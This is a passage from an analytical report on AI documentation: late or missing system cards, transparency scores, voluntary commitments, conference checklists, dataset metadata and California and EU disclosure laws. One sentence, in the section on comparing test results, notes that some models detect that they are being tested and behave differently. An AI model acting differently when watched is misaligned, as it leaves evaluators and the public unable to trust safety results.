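Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, were in the Index and got fairly similar scores: Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). Wan and colleagues think that these companies want to avoid coming last but gain little from coming first. If so, publishing a ranking should mainly improve disclosure by the companies that disclose least, by embarrassing them. Meta still dropped to ninth, after having the highest score in 2023.

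### Late and missing system cards

In 2024, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised governments at an international summit that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and risks. Several releases in early 2025 were a test of whether the companies would keep that promise.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a model card was "forthcoming". The card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests, and Google added a 17-page document with specific results on 28 April, according to TIME. Google justified the delay by calling the release "experimental" and said it would publish a card at the full launch. But it had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

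In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

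OpenAI had been equally late in February, when it published the system card for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (reproduced in AllSides, 2025).

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, even though its owner, Elon Musk, has long warned about the dangers of AI, as Nolan noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls it the company's first.

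These delays matter because people start using a model on the day it comes out. Researchers can still use a card published three weeks later, but it can't help anyone decide whether to adopt the model at launch. It also can't show whether the company looked at the results before releasing the model. Google and OpenAI both said they had tested beforehand, which may well be true. If so, most of the work was already done, and the delay is harder to excuse.

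In 2026, the largest companies seem to have become less likely to release a model without any documentation. Four companies released five models in one week around the start of September: GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta, and both Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Free Systems found enough documentation to make trading cards for all five, and for 23 other models released since April 2025. It had no reason to list models without documentation, so the cards don't show how many of those there were.

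OpenAI also published a card for a pair of voice models, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which suggests that it doesn't reserve cards for its most powerful systems. xAI has published cards for several later versions of Grok, although *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first with extensive documentation. Disclosure laws had begun to apply to some of these companies, so not all of this was voluntary.

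### What the cards contain

Current system cards are much longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had imagined. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards from the large developers, totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take an ordinary reader around two hours.

Long model cards still differ in what they cover. *AI Transparency Atlas* compared the documentation for five leading models of 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most on safety tests, including biological risk, hacking and attempts by outside organisations to break its safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on how the model behaves when it acts on its own, and also assessed the model's welfare. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasised its environmental footprint and how to run it on cheaper hardware, while xAI's for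 Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 covered training data, architecture and safety. Across these five and 100 cards from Hugging Face, the researchers found 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about how to use a model.

The *Atlas* also scored 50 models on their public documentation. Its software searches for the documentation, and three language models vote on whether each topic is detailed, mentioned or absent. Safety topics carry the most weight. The models lost the most points, 148 of a possible 200, on documentation of tests for whether a model deceives people. They lost 124 of 200 on tests of how often they make things up and 116 of 200 on child safety. Some of the 50 were vision models, for which the lack of a deception test may be reasonable.

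xAI was among the highest scorers in the *Atlas*, at around 80%, after sharing last place in the Index. Part of the explanation is timing, since the Index covered Grok 3, which came out before xAI had published any model card. The *Atlas* also gives only 15% of its marks for training data and 5% for hardware, software and energy use, and language models can be lenient judges of documents. But the main lesson is that a company can look open or secretive depending on which questions the scorer asks.

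### What they leave out about training data

AI21 Labs and Writer scored well overall but far below IBM on the make-up of their training data, the subject that companies disclose least. On average, the companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the data's size, languages and subject matter and for giving outsiders access to it. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported on many licensing deals.

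OpenAI's statement about its o3 model is typical. It says the training data included public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this statement no points. The statement would describe almost any large language model, and a novelist couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI had used her books. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is slightly more specific in one footnote, which discloses extra training on anonymised data from people's work in Cursor, a programming tool.

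Large companies are therefore least likely to answer the datasheet questions about consent and collection. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as a reason to say little, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. In theory, legal risk should lead companies with the most awkward data to disclose the least. This pattern is consistent with that theory, but it doesn't prove that any one company is silent because of legal risk.

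### Why readers can't compare the results

If two model cards both report that a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, a customer still can't tell from them which model is safer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a test in which Grok receives several thousand requests that break the company's rules, written in six languages, and another model judges whether it refused. The requests come from an internal dataset, so another company can't run the same test. Other companies may also use different rules and a different judge.

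Campsie and colleagues point out that even when two companies use the same public test, they may give their models different tools, different amounts of time to reason or a different subset of the questions. Several well-known tests have also become too easy, so the best models all score near the top. Harder tests solve this but make it difficult to compare a new model with last year's. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which Anthropic acknowledges can make its own results less reliable.

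Outsiders can rarely check the companies' test results. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the answers will score higher than its abilities warrant.

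Twelve companies reported on capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk results at the time of release. Companies have more reason to publish good capability scores, which attract customers, than a frank account of risks, which could help someone sue them.

### What happens after release

A system card describes a model before most people have used it, while the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what companies say about a model's effects once it is in use. The report comes from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports by or about 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

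They found that the leading companies had made significant progress in disclosing how people use their models, and moderate progress in reporting incidents, sharing user feedback and supporting research on social effects. Other companies had made only limited progress in reporting incidents. The public now knows more than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but it still doesn't know how common most harms are. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, for instance, but the frequency of other kinds of misuse is unknown.

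These facts would show whether the warnings in a system card were any good. Partnership on AI also worries that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information to governments in private. A regulator may need details that would be dangerous to publish, but private reports don't help a customer choose a model or a researcher check a claim.

### The White House commitments

The clearest test of whether companies keep voluntary promises is a set of eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, security, labelling AI-generated images and sound, research on risks, and public reports on each model's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses. There were no penalties for breaking them, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

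*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

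A company could score zero without breaking its promises, because only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to be discreet about security. Some high scores are also misleading. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because their models produced neither.

The public reporting results are the most relevant to model cards. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and all except Apple listed inappropriate uses. But OpenAI, which came first overall, got no credit for reporting limitations or appropriate uses, two of the most basic parts of a model card.

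The table compares the six companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 53% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 80% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 77% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 83% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 67% |

IBM ranks first in both years of the Index but last on the commitments. Companies score well on the commitments for testing programmes, partnerships with government and safety research, which the biggest developers can afford and are willing to publicise. The Index also covers data, computing power and cost, which those developers prefer not to disclose.

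The study can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments require each company to report what it did, especially what it did differently because of its promise.

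Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when asked. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because they were asked to for the Index. The companies and criteria were not the same in the two studies, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### The reasons companies give

Trade secrets are the most common reason for withholding information. In its responses to the Index, Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that it withheld the proprietary information to protect its competitive advantage. Google withheld information on 30 indicators but sometimes gave specific reasons. It said that details of its training data could help people poison the data with harmful material, that its costs were confidential, and that the industry had no standard way of reporting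 environmental effects.

Google's argument about *training compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the most developed. Google says that rivals or attackers could combine this figure with the model's architecture and a summary of its data to work out how the company builds its models. This is a reasonable argument against publishing all three, but a weaker one against publishing compute alone, since Google earned no points for describing its architecture. IBM and Writer publish their compute, though a frontier developer may have more to lose.

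In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) writes that companies already know how much compute they use to train their models and could publish it right away. She points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the company wants to be "extremely transparent", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that the public "deserves to know what is going on". Publishing the training compute for each model would be an easy way to start, although a hospital or a bank would learn very little from it about whether the model suits them.

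Security justifies some secrets better than others. Companies shouldn't be expected to publish the details of their defences against theft, but they can evidently give a useful summary. Eight companies described these defences well enough to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for secrecy on other matters.

OpenAI gave a different reason for not documenting GPT-4.1, which concerned which models need a card at all. The company told CyberScoop that it prioritizes safety testing for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a policy it had announced in 2023. The first version of the White House commitments had almost the same scope, so OpenAI was arguably keeping its promise.

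The rule makes some sense for catastrophic risks, since a model weaker than those already available is unlikely to create new risks. It makes much less sense for the ordinary failures that model cards were meant to reveal. A cheaper, weaker model may have far more users than the best one, and its error rate for older men is the same whether or not a stronger model exists.

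## What happened where documentation became a requirement

OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 needed no system card, but researchers who submit papers to some conferences, and companies that offer models in Europe or California, now have less choice. Nearly all researchers have written something when leaving it out could get their paper rejected immediately, though many of their answers say little. The large companies seem to have waited to comply with laws whose penalties took effect later.

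### A compulsory section at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a broader impact section on its good and bad consequences for society. The section didn't count towards the page limit. About 9% of submissions left it out, according to organisers' figures cited in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021). Accepted papers had to include it in their final version, so the published sections no longer came only from authors careful enough to volunteer them.

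*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". NeurIPS allowed that answer for very theoretical or general work, and about 10% of all papers used it in some form, including 25% of papers on theory and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of the theorists therefore wrote something even though they could have opted out. This is some evidence against the idea that only people with a prior interest will take part, though some may have feared that a reviewer would dislike a blank.

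The requirement reduced differences in who wrote a statement much more than differences in how much effort they put in. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. But 16% had asked someone else for help, and some supporters of the requirement most valued the thinking it prompted. This is modest evidence that requiring a statement can make some people reflect.

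Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Some were as specific as a good model card. One team warned that certain genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, which could widen health gaps. Another, whose software helps plan community health workers' work, noted that automated calls and texts might replace some of those workers. Other statements listed only benefits, or copied the sentence NeurIPS had suggested for work with no foreseeable consequences. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements, usually as a technical advantage. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in 6%.

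Ashurst and colleagues also found that the statements contained more words like "positive" than words like "negative", with averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They call this a crude measure, and 80% of the statements contained at least one word like "negative".

Authors risked little by writing a careless impact statement, because NeurIPS had told them it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, although it reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. A separate ethics review had more effect. The organisers sent 13 papers that reviewers had flagged, all with strong technical reviews, to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. Outside review, backed by the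 power to refuse publication, therefore stopped or changed 11 papers. This is clearer evidence of an effect than anything in the 1,898 impact statements, but it concerns very few papers, which reviewers had flagged because something seemed wrong.

### From a section to a checklist

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Discussion of these effects now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page, but they could use it for another experiment instead.

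NeurIPS warns authors that it will reject a paper without the checklist before anyone reviews it. The warning is in the checklist's instructions, which authors often leave in their papers, as in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject. But authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" to the questions, with a sentence or two of explanation. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) lists the 2024 questions, which include whether the paper discusses its limitations and whether the research conforms to the conference's code of ethics. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) notes that other large conferences on machine learning, computer vision and language have introduced similar requirements about social impact.

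The best evidence on how authors fill in such forms comes from EMNLP, a conference on language processing, which published the checklists of all 3,214 papers in its two main tracks in 2025. One item is for documenting the languages and groups of people the data covers, which amounts to a short data statement. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes the form as encouraged rather than required, but if every accepted paper has one, it is effectively compulsory.

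In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the answers and reported that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. "Dismissed" is a little strong, since the question was whether the paper discussed any risks, and some papers may have few worth discussing. The explanations are stronger evidence. In the larger track, 2,074 "no" answers required an explanation, and 44.9% of these had ten words or fewer, or none at all. Length is a rough guide to quality, because a short sentence can explain that a study involved no personal data, but 213 of the explanations were blank.

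In the same track, 281 of the 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained contradictions. (The paper's abstract gives 6%, which doesn't match this count.) For example, an author might deny using or creating any dataset or software, then claim to have documented it. Such a contradiction is worse than a short answer because it suggests that neither the author nor a reviewer read the whole form.

Some authors also answered "yes" when asked whether they had discussed risks, but pointed to a section that covered only technical weaknesses. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may earn more "yes" answers, but an author who hears of the pattern has a reason to tick "yes" when in doubt. Authors at EMNLP seem to have known that the conference would publish their answers, so expecting readers was not enough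 to make them careful.

In 2020, 90% of NeurIPS papers included at least an attempt at an impact statement, while in 2025 fewer than half of EMNLP's authors said they had discussed risks. The comparison is loose, because the fields differ and the NeurIPS figure includes statements that mention only benefits. Still, the difference is roughly what one would expect when authors can satisfy a form's requirements by answering "no".

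### Dataset descriptions that software can read

NeurIPS requires more of papers that present a dataset. It encouraged datasheets and data statements when it opened a track for such papers in 2021, asked for structured descriptions from 2022, and made one format, Croissant, compulsory in 2025. A Croissant file describes a dataset in fixed fields that search engines and training software can read. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 main fields in the current version. Ten hold core facts such as the dataset's name, creator, licence and language. The other 20, called Responsible AI fields, cover much of what a datasheet does, including how and when the makers collected the data, how they labelled it, what is missing, and which uses and limits they see. NeurIPS has required the Responsible AI fields since 2026.

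A team that dislikes these rules can submit its dataset paper to another conference. In a 2025 survey of conferences, Winata and colleagues found that two other leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, did not require a datasheet or checklist for dataset papers. The main computer vision conferences did not require one either.

Outside academia, Croissant has spread mainly through hosting sites. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all support it, and Hugging Face alone has more than 500,000 public datasets. Software can work out some fields from the data files, so someone who uploads a spreadsheet may publish a Croissant description without having heard of the format. The number of datasets with a Croissant file is therefore a poor measure of how diligent their makers were. Software can't determine from a file why somebody collected the data or whether the people in it consented.

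Arda and colleagues checked papers about 602 datasets, mostly popular ones, for the required information. The average paper covered 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64%. Nearly all named the dataset and its creators, and over 90% discussed uses and limitations. Fewer than a quarter stated when the data was collected, identified missing data, or explained how the makers had filled the gaps. A language model extracted the information, and people checked its work for 102 of the papers. Those papers lacked information for 35.6% of the Responsible AI fields, compared with 11.9% of the core fields.

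The study doesn't measure compliance with the NeurIPS rule, because it covers the papers, not the Croissant files that authors submit, but it suggests how much authors would have to add. Discussion of limitations is far more common in these papers than on Hugging Face model cards, which fits the earlier finding that researchers write about them because their field expects it.

Sixteen percent of authors with papers accepted in 2025 reported difficulties with submission, mainly over where to host their data and how to produce the Croissant file. Language models can draft this file from a paper, but in tests by Arda and colleagues they did worst on the long Responsible AI answers.

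Fixed fields don't guarantee comparable answers. Trained annotators who checked a model's work agreed slightly less often than chance would predict about the "publisher" of a dataset, because some took it to mean the hosting site and others the conference or the authors' university. Thousands of authors filling in the same field in a hurry are unlikely to be more consistent.

### What the laws ask for

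A conference can refuse a paper, but it can't impose requirements on a company that doesn't want to publish one. Three recent laws apply regardless of publication, and the table shows whom they cover.

| Law | Who has to write | What the public gets | Small and open-source developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies and others that offer such a model in the EU | A summary of the training content, on an official template | Open-source models escape the technical documentation unless they pose a "systemic risk", but still need the public summary | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026, and until 2 August 2027 for older models |
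| California's AB 2013 | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state | A summary of the training data on 12 topics | No exemption | In force since 1 January 2026, with no penalties of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report with each new model | The threshold leaves out almost everyone small, and the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers |

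The EU's technical documentation covers how a company trained and tested its model and what the tests found. The company gives it to regulators on request and gives a separate version to businesses that build on the model. The public sees neither, only a narrower summary of the training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summary's template as a six-page form. In it, the company identifies itself and the model, lists its data sources (public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data), and explains how it handled illegal content and copyright holders' objections to data mining.

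Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major company, although many major companies had released updated models since the template appeared. The duty had applied to new models for five months by then, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until August. During those five months, the law worked much like a voluntary commitment for the large companies. The count was made before fines became possible, so it does not show what the companies did afterwards.

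SB 53 comes closest to requiring a model card. Developers must report the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the languages it supports, and the kinds of output it can produce. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. They may redact trade secrets if they explain why. The law doesn't require error rates by group, which were central to the original model card proposal. Most of the companies it covers already published system cards, so their 2026 cards can't show how much the law added.

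AB 2013 allows a rough comparison of disclosure before and after it became a legal requirement. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (from the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) describes what OpenAI has published under the law. The disclosure covers all the company's systems together and groups the sources in almost the same way as the earlier statement about o3, adding only synthetic data and a starting date of around 2018. A novelist still can't learn from it whether OpenAI used her books, and the law doesn't expressly give her the right to know.

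*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *specification gap*. Lawmakers say they want to protect privacy or copyright, then require a description too general to do it. The novelist needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets someone submit a text and learn whether the training data contains it.

### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes three arguments. It says that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that making it reveal its secrets amounts to taking its property, and that the law is too vague to follow.

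In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force for now, and xAI has published a disclosure under it in similarly broad terms. A win on appeal would suspend the law only temporarily, because no court has yet settled the constitutional questions.

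Much depends on which test the judges apply. xAI wants *strict scrutiny*, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. The first judge used an intermediate test, and California prefers a looser one for factual statements about products. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, opponents of the suit warn that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, though they think the company will probably lose. The Knight Institute defends free speech but does not side with xAI. In the brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should review laws that promote accurate information about commercial products less strictly.

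In the dispute over secrets, California's lawyers say the summaries are so general that xAI can't point to a specific secret it would lose. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California's argument is awkward for the state, because the more general the summaries are, the less an illustrator or a novelist can learn from them. But some facts are useful to the public and almost no use to a competitor. For example, someone deciding whether to describe an illness to a chatbot would like to know whether the company trains on users' conversations.

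### The arguments over compulsion

The strongest argument for a requirement is that it reaches people who would never have volunteered. The requirements at NeurIPS and EMNLP covered every accepted paper in the tracks studied, whereas about a third of models on Hugging Face still have no card. A requirement also protects candid developers, who may lose customers if they admit a fault while competitors say nothing, because admitting one doesn't single them out when everyone has to answer the same question.

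However, a law can more easily require disclosure than make it specific. In Grossman's example of the boxes of apples, a law could make every seller state a truthful minimum, and the seller with an empty box would say "at least zero". Suspicious buyers would learn as much from that as from silence. Trusting buyers might be worse off if they took the existence of an official document as a good sign.

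Whether a team gives more than a minimal answer depends on what a poor one costs. Suppose that a careful answer costs a team 10 and a vague one costs 1. Someone checks a share *p* of the documents and imposes a penalty *F* for vagueness. A team that cares only about its own costs will answer carefully if

10 < 1 + p × F, so p × F > 9

If a regulator checks 2% of the documents, the penalty has to exceed 450. If it checks 20%, a penalty of 45 is enough. A conference could check rarely, because rejection hurts an author badly, but NeurIPS set *F* close to zero in 2020 when it promised not to reject papers over the statement alone. Its checklist heavily penalizes a missing form but, as far as the instructions show, sets no fixed penalty for a poor answer. EMNLP's results roughly match what this rule predicts for such a form.

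The documentation is also difficult to check. Shen and colleagues point out that testing a finished model reveals little about its training data, since a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it. Questioning a chatbot won't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it. Regulators may have to rely on complaints from those workers or from firms that sold the data.

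Documentation requirements burden some developers more than others. NeurIPS papers whose authors all worked in China had impact statements averaging 135 words, compared with 182 for papers from the United States, and Ashurst and colleagues suggest that writing in English may partly explain the difference. AB 2013 requires the same 12 topics from OpenAI as from an individual who fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public, even though that individual often doesn't know what data the original developer trained on. A threshold like SB 53's avoids this problem, but it also exempts nearly every model on Hugging Face, where documentation is weakest.

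The studies of NeurIPS, EMNLP and Croissant all examine text. None followed the research after publication to see whether it harmed anyone, so they can't show whether required documentation prevents harm.

### Between a free choice and a law

Better forms are the easiest way to improve answers without new penalties. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that checklists disable follow-up questions after an author answers "no" to the main one, and reject empty explanations. This would remove the contradictions with almost no effort. They also propose a minimum word count, which would probably produce longer filler. Automatic defaults, such as the Croissant fields that hosting sites fill in, help people who forget or don't know the format, but do little to get information from a developer who doesn't want to disclose it.

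Customers can put more pressure on a developer by refusing to buy without documentation. A hospital could demand error rates for patients like its own and sign a confidentiality agreement to see them, which would address most of the concern about secrecy. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses already score higher on the Transparency Index, though other differences between the companies may explain that. Purchasing conditions don't apply to models that people download for free, and they protect third parties only if the buyer cares about them.

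Purchasing works better with a common standard, because small suppliers would struggle if every customer wrote its own form. A consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a proposal for one in September 2025. This "zero draft" has one template for datasets and one for models, and the plan is to pass it to the International Organization for Standardization. The draft is not binding by itself, but a buyer could require its use in a contract.

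In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) propose keeping the NIST templates current by regularly comparing them with model cards on Hugging Face. Standards in this field do go out of date quickly. But they acknowledge that by "best practices" they mean common ones. Developers commonly leave out a model's limits, so a template that followed the average card too closely might eventually drop its questions about them.

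Of these options, only outside audits test whether the answers are true. Winata and colleagues think reviewers lack the time and tools to judge dataset documentation, and propose scoring it against explicit criteria with help from language models. Human auditors could use such scores to decide where to look first, but a language model that reads only the document can't check whether it matches the data. Auditors with access to the data could check this, and could also answer the novelist's question without the company publishing anything. Full audits are too expensive for every upload, so they make most sense for widely used or high-stakes systems, perhaps with random checks on the rest. Someone other than the company should probably choose the auditor, since an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.
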